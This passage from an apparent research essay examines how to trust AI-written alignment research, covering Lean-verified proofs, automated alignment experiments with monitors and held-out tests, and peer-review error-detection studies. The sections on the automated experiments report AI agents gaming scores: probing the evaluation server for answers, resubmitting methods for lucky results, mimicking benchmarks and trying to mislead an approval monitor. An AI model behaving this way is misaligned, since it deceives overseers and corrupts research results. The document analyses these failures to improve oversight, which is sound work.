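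Carlsmith replies that much alignment research has measurable outcomes and that further experiments can correct its errors. He adds that companies have a strong commercial reason to solve the evaluation problem, because an AI that flatters its users or cheats on tests also causes trouble in drug discovery, business planning and AI capabilities research. Methods that fix the problem there may carry over to alignment. But he also thinks companies might automate capabilities research first and solve the harder evaluation problems too late.

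Measurable outcomes make it easier to tell whether an experiment worked, but researchers still have to judge what a lower rate of lying in a test implies about a more capable system outside the test. The argument is therefore weakest against claims about the experiment itself, such as whether a new training method improves a given score, and strongest against claims about whether a future system is safe.

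Another reader of the paper thought it exaggerated the danger of false confidence. People who know that AI-written work contains hidden errors will trust it less, even if they can't locate the errors. Millions of AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. On this view, the main harm is wasted effort, and decision-makers would mostly stay close to what they already believed.

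This is a good objection to the idea that people would simply accept whatever agents write. But readers have to know how much to discount the work, and the pass rate barely helps with that, since in the earlier example 97% and 98.5% go with very different shares of flawed papers. And if readers discount the work so heavily that a million papers count for as much as a few thousand, automation speeds up alignment research much less than it was meant to.

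An engineer who tests machines such as self-driving cars argued that people can supervise some of these tasks better than the paper suggests. Companies in that industry are adopting coverage-driven verification, which *Coverage-driven alignment* proposes to borrow for AI alignment. Engineers list the kinds of situation that matter, measure how many of them the tests have covered and keep looking for kinds they missed. This makes part of a vague judgement about safety measurable. But the engineer conceded that the method doesn't solve the problem of correlated evidence and can't show whether a proxy measure is related to alignment. The engineer thinks the hardest remaining cases are those where a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

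Another objection was that the paper treats alignment research as a series of safety tests on the next model. Many people hope that AI systems will instead work out a complete theory of how to build safe minds, doing centuries of human work in a few years. Such a theory might replace many loosely connected experiments with one argument, which would reduce the problem of combining evidence. People would still have to understand the argument well enough to rely on it. If it were a mathematical proof, a computer could check every step, but someone would have to judge whether the theorem's definitions describe the system the laboratory is about to deploy.

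## The third position: replace reading with tests the author cannot influence

A computer can check a mathematical proof without anyone having to trust the author, as long as the author writes out every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls this a formal proof, one checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Formal proofs used to be very slow to write. The one for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

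People who hold the third position want alignment results to be judged, as far as possible, by tests the AI agent cannot influence. Researchers would choose a test in advance, keep the agent away from it and judge the work by the result, so that it doesn't matter how convincing the agent's paper is.

### A proof that nobody has to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. No referee could read that much, but a day later the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

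- The formal statement is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and not a different one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outside programmers wrote in other languages.

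*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs many of these checks. An author could "prove" anything in Lean by adding a convenient axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Sutherland, who works at MIT, therefore listed the axioms behind the result and found only Lean's three standard ones. He also confirmed that the proof used an exact copy of the official Mathlib files, so nobody had altered its definitions. One checker took 28 minutes and another just over three. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the files and repeat the checks.

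Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, where Alpöge works. A journal would hesitate to let an author's employer supply the referee, but it hardly matters here because many other people compiled the same code and anyone can run a different checker on the result.

The checkers could still contain mistakes. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that a small program called the kernel has to approve every Lean proof. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, so Lean's developers recommend using several checkers in the hope that they don't share a bug. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone told it to. He nevertheless wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes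 with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

An invalid proof therefore has almost no chance of passing, whoever wrote it. In the formula for updating on a favourable review, P(pass | unsound) is close to zero, so the likelihood ratio is very large. It stays very large even if the author becomes more persuasive, whereas a human reviewer's approval would lose its value as evidence.

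### What people still have to check

A checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. This is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is two lines long. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of 1/2.

Other statements are easier to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The faulty version applies to all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Nobody could prove this version, so the mistake would come to light. A mistake that made the theorem too weak would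 be more dangerous, because an agent could prove the weak version and every checker would accept the proof.

A proof can also cover less than a reader assumes. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader told that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume the code proves the conjecture.

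Sometimes the statement alone takes a lot of reading. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

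Alignment researchers would have an even harder time, because they have no agreed formal definition of honesty or scheming to use in a theorem, as mathematicians have for the zeta function. People who want tests that an author can't influence have therefore mostly turned to experiments that a computer scores.

### Nine agents and one score

The experiment with nine AARs that Anthropic published in April 2026 is an early example. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

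PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The student is the strong model after training with the weak teacher's help, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when researchers train it on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 75% right has a PGR of 0.75, because it recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling.

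The agents worked on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces. Each agent sent its predictions to a server, which returned a score, the performance gap recovered (PGR), so no human had to find the method convincing. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the two human researchers, who had tuned four existing methods.

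Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, the latter still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 in mathematics and made the student worse than its teacher in coding. It relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

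The results were weaker on a production model. Training Claude Sonnet 4 with one of the agents' methods improved its score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. They suspect that the way they asked Sonnet 4 for its preferences was too crude. But they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on.

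### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and saw whether they worked. Others retrained a model with many random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that control the randomness in a run, and kept the version that happened to score highest.

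Agents also extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time, resubmitting the whole set and seeing whether the score went up or down. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

Anthropic caught these tricks and disqualified the entries, but none of the researchers had predicted them. The researchers tried to fix each loophole, and the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

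Researchers normally compare methods on a validation set and then measure the winner once on a separate test set. The agents could query the test set as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues concede that it was "essentially" a validation set. The 0.97 therefore measures how well the agents could optimise their score on that set, and the results in mathematics and coding are better evidence that the method works elsewhere.

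A test on unfamiliar data doesn't catch every trick either. Wen and colleagues had set aside harder mathematics and coding problems to see whether methods would carry over. Some methods that exploited patterns in the data did just as well on the harder problems, because those problems contained the same patterns. Keeping a test secret stops an agent from tuning its method to that test, but it doesn't remove a flaw that the secret test shares with the visible one.

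Anthropic concluded that automated researchers need evaluations they can't tamper with and people who inspect both their results and their methods. So even this approach still requires some reading. That reading is manageable for now, since Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to develop them.

### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

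In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner were much more careful about gaming. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small open models to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. These included deception, flattery, inventing facts and obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks).

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, received a score and tried again. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It combined these figures with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't do well by concentrating on the easy benchmarks. A method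 that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would average 60%, but its geometric mean would be zero.

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking, which here means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For deception, it was 82%.

Chen and colleagues surrounded the score with other checks. The table lists what each guards against and what could still go wrong.

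| Safeguard | Guards against | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes up its method before training and can't change the write-up later | Inventing a reason for the result after seeing it | Trying many methods and reporting the luckiest |
| AI monitors read the code before it runs | Training on benchmark data, copying a stronger model, and code that doesn't match the write-up | Tricks that the monitors also miss |
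| The agents have no access to a held-out benchmark | Tuning a method to that test or extracting its answers | Flaws that the hidden and visible benchmarks share |
| The trained model takes three tests of general ability | Fixes that wreck the model | Moderate losses, and losses of other abilities |
| An AI auditor questions the trained model | Fixes that work only in a benchmark's format | Bad behaviour that the auditor doesn't provoke or recognise |
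| Researchers repeat the training on larger models | Methods that work on only one small model | Failure on much larger models |

The frozen write-up addresses a weakness of ordinary papers. A researcher who gets a surprising result can rewrite the introduction to make the result look expected, and a reviewer who sees only the final manuscript can't tell. In this study, the agent had to describe its reasoning, data, training objective and settings before it had any results. A monitor then compared the write-up with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way or if the write-up left out something another researcher would need to repeat the work. If the agent edited the code afterwards, it had to get approval again.

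The monitor that enforced the training-data rules was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share the agents' blind spots and is a less independent check than a different model or a person would be.

The study also closed two of the loopholes from April. The agents handed over a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could no longer change one answer to see what happened to the score. Only the evaluator could read the held-out data, which belonged to a separate account on the computer. The agents didn't get scores on that data, so they couldn't pick a lucky result on it. The top method for each of the ten failures still beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark.

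Chen and colleagues next ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI invents a situation that might provoke the bad behaviour and talks to the model for up to five turns. An AI judge then scores the worst thing the model did. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the originals.

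### What the monitor caught

After the runs, an AI monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every suspicious case. This process identified 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it had built training data to resemble a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the monitor that approves methods. Some cases fell into more than one category.

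Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The study reports none of the 39 as results. The monitor found cheating in 2.4% of methods, but nobody knows how much it missed. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. A firmer figure would require checking a sample of the other 1,562 methods by hand.

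### Were the agents better than people?

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a method for one failure from a subset of seven. The team then carried out the proposals and scored them the same way. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

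The researchers couldn't see their scores and revise their ideas, while the agents could try about 150 methods per failure. The scoring made this handicap worse, because a proposal had to improve every benchmark to score above zero, and a researcher whose proposal missed one had no second attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the test of general abilities and scored above zero.

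Taking the best of many attempts also inflates the result, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 methods all close exactly 50% of the gap, but chance typically moves a measurement up or down by 4 points. The highest of the 150 measurements would be about 61%. An equally good human idea, measured once, would score 50% on average. The agents that resubmitted unchanged methods deliberately exploited this effect.

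One of Anthropic's charts makes the difference between the agents and people look especially large. For deception, it shows 85% for the agents and 20% for people, but the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human proposals. When Anthropic compares the best method from each group, the agents' method is only 20% better. Those two methods were also very similar, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure.

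Chen and colleagues take the contest as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison between people and agents. The results support that claim. The top methods also worked on a benchmark that wasn't used to choose them, which luck in choosing the best of 150 can't explain.

### A capability check that misses moderate harm

A model that refuses every request would never help with a harmful one, but it would be useless. To rule out such fixes, Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 tasks that require following precise instructions. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

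This rule is lenient. With 200 questions and a score of about 70%, each interval extends roughly 6 points in both directions, so the trained model's score can fall by almost 13 points before the intervals separate. Chen and colleagues estimate the smallest drop the check would catch at roughly 11 to 13 points, and write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

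The scores suggest that training did some damage. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten of the best methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, though no drop was large enough to fail the check. If training had no effect on instruction-following, the probability of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,000, assuming the comparisons were independent. They aren't fully independent, since some of the ten share an untrained model, but a real loss is still a much more likely explanation than chance. The method for reward hacking also lowered the model's mathematics score by 10 points.

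Anthropic reports in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". In the web version of the report, Chen and colleagues write more carefully that the methods "largely" preserve general capability. An automatic check removes the author's influence over the result, but people still choose the threshold and decide how to describe a pass.

### What the benchmarks stand in for

Chen and colleagues consider this kind of work fairly safe to automate because fixes are tested on a benchmark rather than judged by a person who might be fooled. But people still chose the benchmarks. Before accepting one, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's responses to check that the answer key was right and the questions provoked the intended behaviour.

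A high score also covers a narrower range of behavior than names like "deception" and "power seeking" suggest. The deception benchmarks measure whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A model that lies because it has been told to may need a different fix, and Chen and colleagues deliberately chose a held-out benchmark that tests for the same cause of lying as the visible ones. For power seeking, the held-out test used other games from a benchmark the agents were already working on. These tests show that a fix works in new situations of a similar kind, but they were not designed to show that the model has become honest in general.

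Using several benchmarks helps, because methods the agents developed on only one didn't carry over to other tests. But methods with similar scores can still behave differently. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues made the agents propose more original methods, which matched or beat the usual ones on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the more original method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on flattery.

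The last part of the study came closer to the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which one generation of AI helps align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%.

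This result is impressive because Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples. But its task was to improve the Petri score, which had been an independent test in the main experiment, so a good Petri score is weaker evidence here than it was for the ten small models. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether any of the improvements would survive long training on other tasks, which a company might well do before releasing a model.

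### Research that has no score

In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that tasks with an easily verified numerical result are suitable even for AI systems that nobody trusts, and that researchers should build more such benchmarks. People could then work on problems that are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. They would also have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

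The April study gives some reason to doubt that such tasks can be safely given to untrusted agents. The PGR was easy to calculate, but the agents still found ways to raise it that the researchers hadn't foreseen. Work by an untrusted agent has to be judged by a score that is hard to game, and designing one takes skill.

Many questions may have no such score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives the example of forecasting the risks of future AI systems. Another is detecting deception, which requires knowing what a model believes and intends. *TASTE* aims to measure how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. It had no outcome to compare the judgements with, so it used the opinions of experienced researchers as the answer key.

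The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that people were strongly confident in. They estimate that human researchers agree with the resulting 92 comparisons 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model they mention, agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A score of 100% would show that a model shares these researchers' preferences, including any mistaken ones.

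## Do reviewers catch hoaxes, fabricated papers and planted errors?

When research has no score, someone has to read it to judge its quality. Hoaxers and researchers have tested what reviewers notice by giving them papers with deliberately planted flaws.

A bad paper may appear in a journal because nobody reviewed it, because the reviewers missed the flaw, or because the editor accepted it after a reviewer pointed out the flaw. Reviewers are at fault only when they missed a flaw they could have seen, though people who write about hoaxes often blame them in all three cases.

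### Hoaxes, nonsense and formulas

In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a parody in the cultural studies journal *Social Text*. It argued, in deliberately empty language, that physical reality is a social construct. The editors didn't send it to a physicist or any other outside reviewer, so the hoax may reflect on their judgement but didn't test peer review.

The same goes for most papers by SCIgen, a program that three MIT students released in 2005 to string computer science jargon into grammatical but meaningless sentences. A conference accepted one of its first papers without reviewing it. *The Peer Review Process* notes that some authors later used the program to lengthen their publication lists. Cyril Labbé developed ways to find such papers, and in 2021 he and Guillaume Cabanac reported 243 of them from 19 publishers, or an estimated 75 in every million computing papers. Anyone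 in the field would recognize one as nonsense within a page, so reviewers probably read few of them. Modern AI systems write papers that make sense, so even a careful reader can't spot the bad ones as easily.

In the "grievance studies" hoax of 2017 and 2018, James Lindsay, Peter Boghossian and Helen Pluckrose sent 20 hoax papers to journals in gender studies and neighbouring fields. The journals had accepted seven by the time the hoax became public. Reviewers read the papers, and several wrote detailed comments that the hoaxers used to improve their next version. Some papers used invented data, which a reviewer might doubt but couldn't check from the manuscript. Others defended absurd conclusions in the usual style of the field, and people still disagree about whether accepting those was a factual mistake or a difference of opinion. The hoaxers sent no serious papers for comparison.

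Paper mills sell ready-made manuscripts to researchers who need publications, and these manuscripts tend to be dull, plausible and formulaic. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, counted papers that link one health condition to one other factor in a large public survey of Americans' health. About four a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, and 190 appeared in the first ten months of 2024. The arithmetic in each may be right, but anyone who tests enough pairs will find some that look related by chance, and the reviewer of a single paper can't see how many pairs people tested.

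### One bad paper, 304 journals

The journalist John Bohannon ran a much larger hoax and kept better records. For Science's *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), he wrote a program that produced hundreds of versions of one paper, in which a molecule from a lichen slows the growth of cancer cells. The versions had the same data and mistakes but different molecules, lichens, cells and invented authors.

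Two groups of molecular biologists at Harvard helped John Bohannon make the mistakes in his fake paper obvious but boring, and a reviewer could spot them without code or raw data. According to the caption of the first graph, higher doses have a stronger effect, but the graph shows the same effect at every dose. The treated cells sat in a solution containing a lot of alcohol, which is toxic to cells, but the untreated cells didn't. A second experiment supposedly shows that the molecule makes cells more sensitive to radiation, but the comparison cells received no radiation.

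Between January and August 2013, Bohannon sent the paper to one journal from each of 304 open-access publishers, which charge authors a fee on publication. By the time his article went to press, 157 journals had accepted it and 98 had rejected it. Another 29 seemed abandoned, and 20 were still considering it. About 60% of the 255 decisions came with no sign of peer review. Of the 106 journals that visibly reviewed the paper, 70% accepted it, mostly after comments on layout, formatting and language. Only 36 of the 304 submissions received comments on any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

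These figures are enough for a rough breakdown of the 157 acceptances, since 70% of 106 is about 74.

| What went wrong | Acceptances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No sign that anyone reviewed the paper | about 83 | 53% |
| Reviewers commented but noticed no scientific problem | about 58 | 37% |
| A reviewer noticed a problem and the editor accepted the paper | 16 | 10% |

More than half of the acceptances therefore came from journals that charged a fee but did not review the paper. When journals did review it, reviewers noticed a scientific problem in about a third of cases. Some of the 16 editors who overrode a reviewer may have thought the problems had been fixed. Whenever a reviewer raised a serious objection, Bohannon sent back a version with more photographs of lichens and more detail on methods but the same fatal flaws, and an editor who didn't compare the two versions could have mistaken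 this for a correction.

Critics objected to his choice of journals. He took 121 of the publishers from a list of suspected "predatory" ones kept by Jeffrey Beall, a librarian in Colorado. Another 16 were on both that list and the Directory of Open Access Journals, which is supposed to include only respectable titles. Of the publishers on Beall's list that reached a decision, 82% accepted the paper, which is roughly what one would expect. But 45% of the publishers in the directory also accepted it, and the critics' objection doesn't explain that as easily.

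He also had no comparison group, as he conceded in Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers*. He had wanted to include subscription journals but gave up because they can take more than a year to decide. Commentators quoted in Language Log's *The open access hoax and other failures of peer review* argued that he had therefore found a weakness of peer review in general and blamed it on open access. His results also varied widely among open-access journals. *PLOS ONE*, which has a reputation for lax standards, was the only one to ask about the paper's ethical problems, and it rejected the paper for its poor science.

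Bohannon sent no sound papers, so nobody knows how often these journals accept sound work. His figures still limit how strong the evidence from an acceptance can be. A journal can accept at most all the sound papers it receives, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the flawed paper's acceptance rate. That limit is 1/0.45, or about 2.2, for the directory's publishers and about 1.2 for Beall's. If a reader gave a paper an even chance of being sound, and the alternative was a paper as bad as Bohannon's, an acceptance could raise that chance to at most 69% for the directory's group and 55% for Beall's.

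Hakan Arslan, an editor at the *European Journal of Chemistry*, which accepted the paper, told Bohannon that the hoax exposed a breakdown of trust, because journals assume that authors supply correct information. That is a fair defence for failing to catch invented data, but not for overlooking the lack of a control group, which the paper describes openly.

### Planted errors at medical journals

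Medical editors have run better experiments on reviewers who do read what they receive. For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote up a fictitious trial of a migraine drug with ten major errors and sent it to all the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal, 203 of whom replied. Those who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% for those who recommended acceptance. 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*.

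In the same year, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues reported a trial at the BMJ, a general medical journal. They took a paper that the journal was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. The average reviewer commented on two of the weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none, according to *Peer review*, an editorial by Smith (1997), who was then the BMJ's editor.

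Godlee's team had divided the reviewers into five groups to see whether they did better when they didn't know the authors' names or when they had to sign their reports. Neither made a detectable difference. One group didn't know it was in a study, and its results were no different either, so the low numbers are probably not due to reviewers making less effort because they knew the review was a test.

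The largest trial, also at the BMJ, tested whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues recruited 609 reviewers and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers. The papers were about ways of organising medical care, which any medical reviewer should have been able to comment on. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a third got no training. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

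| Study | Major errors planted | Average found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Godlee | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

The figures for the three BMJ papers come from a later analysis by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. The rate varies strikingly little between journals, papers and lists of errors.

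Training reviewers helped a little, but not for long. On the second paper, untrained reviewers found 2.13 major errors, those who had attended the workshop found 2.96, and those who had studied at home found 3.14. By the third paper, the untrained group had improved to 2.71, and the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, found usable figures on error detection in only one. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. The review rates that evidence as low-certainty.

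Trained reviewers also became more willing to reject, and this effect lasted. Of the group that studied at home, 92% recommended rejecting the second paper and 91% the third, compared with 76% and 74% of the untrained group. All the papers deserved rejection, so the trial can't show whether training made reviewers better at telling flawed papers from sound ones. If it mainly made them harsher, they would have rejected more sound papers too, and the likelihood ratio might not have changed.

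### Did the reviewers simply stop looking?

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, took part in one of the BMJ experiments without knowing it. She told the editors that the paper had fatal flaws, listed three and offered to look for more, but they never asked her to. She thinks many reviewers would do the same, and she is surely right that listing every fault of a hopeless paper makes no sense. If so, counts of the errors reviewers reported would understate what they noticed, a possibility Schroter and colleagues also raise.

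Stopping early can't fully explain why reviewers missed errors. If reviewers had stopped once they had found enough to reject a paper, those who recommended rejection should have reported fewer errors than the others, but they reported more. Reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments. For each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers who were content to publish the paper had no reason to stop early, yet most of them missed this flaw, which was one of the paper's worst. Stopping early also can't explain why 16% of the reviewers in Godlee's trial found no errors.

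A paper with nine major errors is also easier to reject than most bad papers. Untrained reviewers in the 2004 trial found barely two errors in the second paper, yet three-quarters of them recommended rejection, since one or two errors are enough to justify it. If a paper's only serious flaw is a leak of test data into training, reviewers have just one serious error to find, so the chance that they catch it depends on the detection rate for individual errors.

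### What more reviewers add

Suppose each reviewer has a probability *d* of noticing a particular flaw, and whether one reviewer notices it has no bearing on whether another does. All *k* reviewers then miss it with probability (1 − *d*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ

With *d* = 0.3, about what the medical trials found, three reviewers would catch 66% of such flaws (1 − 0.7³) and ten would catch 97%. By this calculation, a journal could make up for inattentive reviewers by recruiting more of them.

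The calculation fails if some flaws are hard for every reviewer to notice. Throughout the table, the average reviewer finds 30% of flaws, but the flaws differ in how easy they are to notice.

| Chance that a reviewer notices a flaw | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every flaw | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 55% for half of them, 5% for the other half | 30% | 53% | 70% |
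| 60% for half of them, none for the other half | 30% | 47% | 50% |

In the last row, no reviewer finds half of the errors, so the panel can never catch more than 50% however large it grows. A flaw in code that no reviewer opens is an error of this kind. The BMJ results look more like the lower rows than the top one, because reviewers found biased randomisation far more often than the average error and were especially poor at noticing problems with the context of a study.

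### AI reviewers on the same kind of test

AI reviewers now do much better than 30% on many tests of this kind, though the results depend heavily on which errors are used. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early experiment by Liu and Shah in which language models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers. In *FLAWS* (2025), where each error invalidates one of a paper's key claims, GPT-5 found 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper. *ProReviewer* (2026) uses 115 papers with one false finding, result or conclusion each. It reports that its own small model found 27% of these errors, and that the reviewing method of AI-Scientist-v2, a later version of Sakana AI's paper-writing system, found 21% using a much larger model.

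Stronger systems find most planted errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, put errors into papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of them when it read each paper in one go, and 71.6% when a program led it through the paper passage by passage and kept a running summary of definitions and claims. Litvak reports nearly the same share for psychology papers, 71 out of 100. His first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, and he got a useful test only after he began deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. Detection rates therefore depend on which errors are planted as well as on the reviewer.

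Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran the most informative of these tests, because they also gave the AI reviewers unaltered copies of the papers. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints. Some errors misreported a cited paper, some corrupted a number or an equation, and the rest were general problems such as a conflict between methods and results. The table shows the three systems that did best overall in astrophysics. Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewer, runs code to check numbers and fetches the papers a manuscript cites. GPT-5.5 only read the manuscript. Claude Code could run programs and download papers if it chose to.

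| Reviewer and field | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors | False criticisms on unaltered papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, astrophysics | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% | 3.4% |
| Claude Code, astrophysics | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% | 3.5% |
| Skepthical, machine learning | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% | 4.0% |
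| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% | 13.0% |
| Claude Code, machine learning | 60% | 87% | 71% | 76% | 73% | 6.8% |

All three had detailed instructions. When Claude Code was given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, it found 29% of the errors in astrophysics, compared with 61% under the detailed instructions. It could run calculations in both cases, but with the short request it read the paper and replied without writing any scripts. Even with the long instructions, it never fetched a cited paper. Human reviewers who don't open the ZIP file of code behave in much the same way. Making the check compulsory worked for Skepthical.

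Some important errors were harder for the AI reviewers to find than trivial ones. Among the general problems, the capable systems found on average 71% of planted typos in the machine learning papers. They found only 45% of the errors in the next category, which included methods that didn't match the results and appeals to nonexistent evidence. In astrophysics the figures were 54% and 41%. These are rough estimates, with 15 papers in each field, but a high overall score can include many errors that don't affect whether a paper is right.

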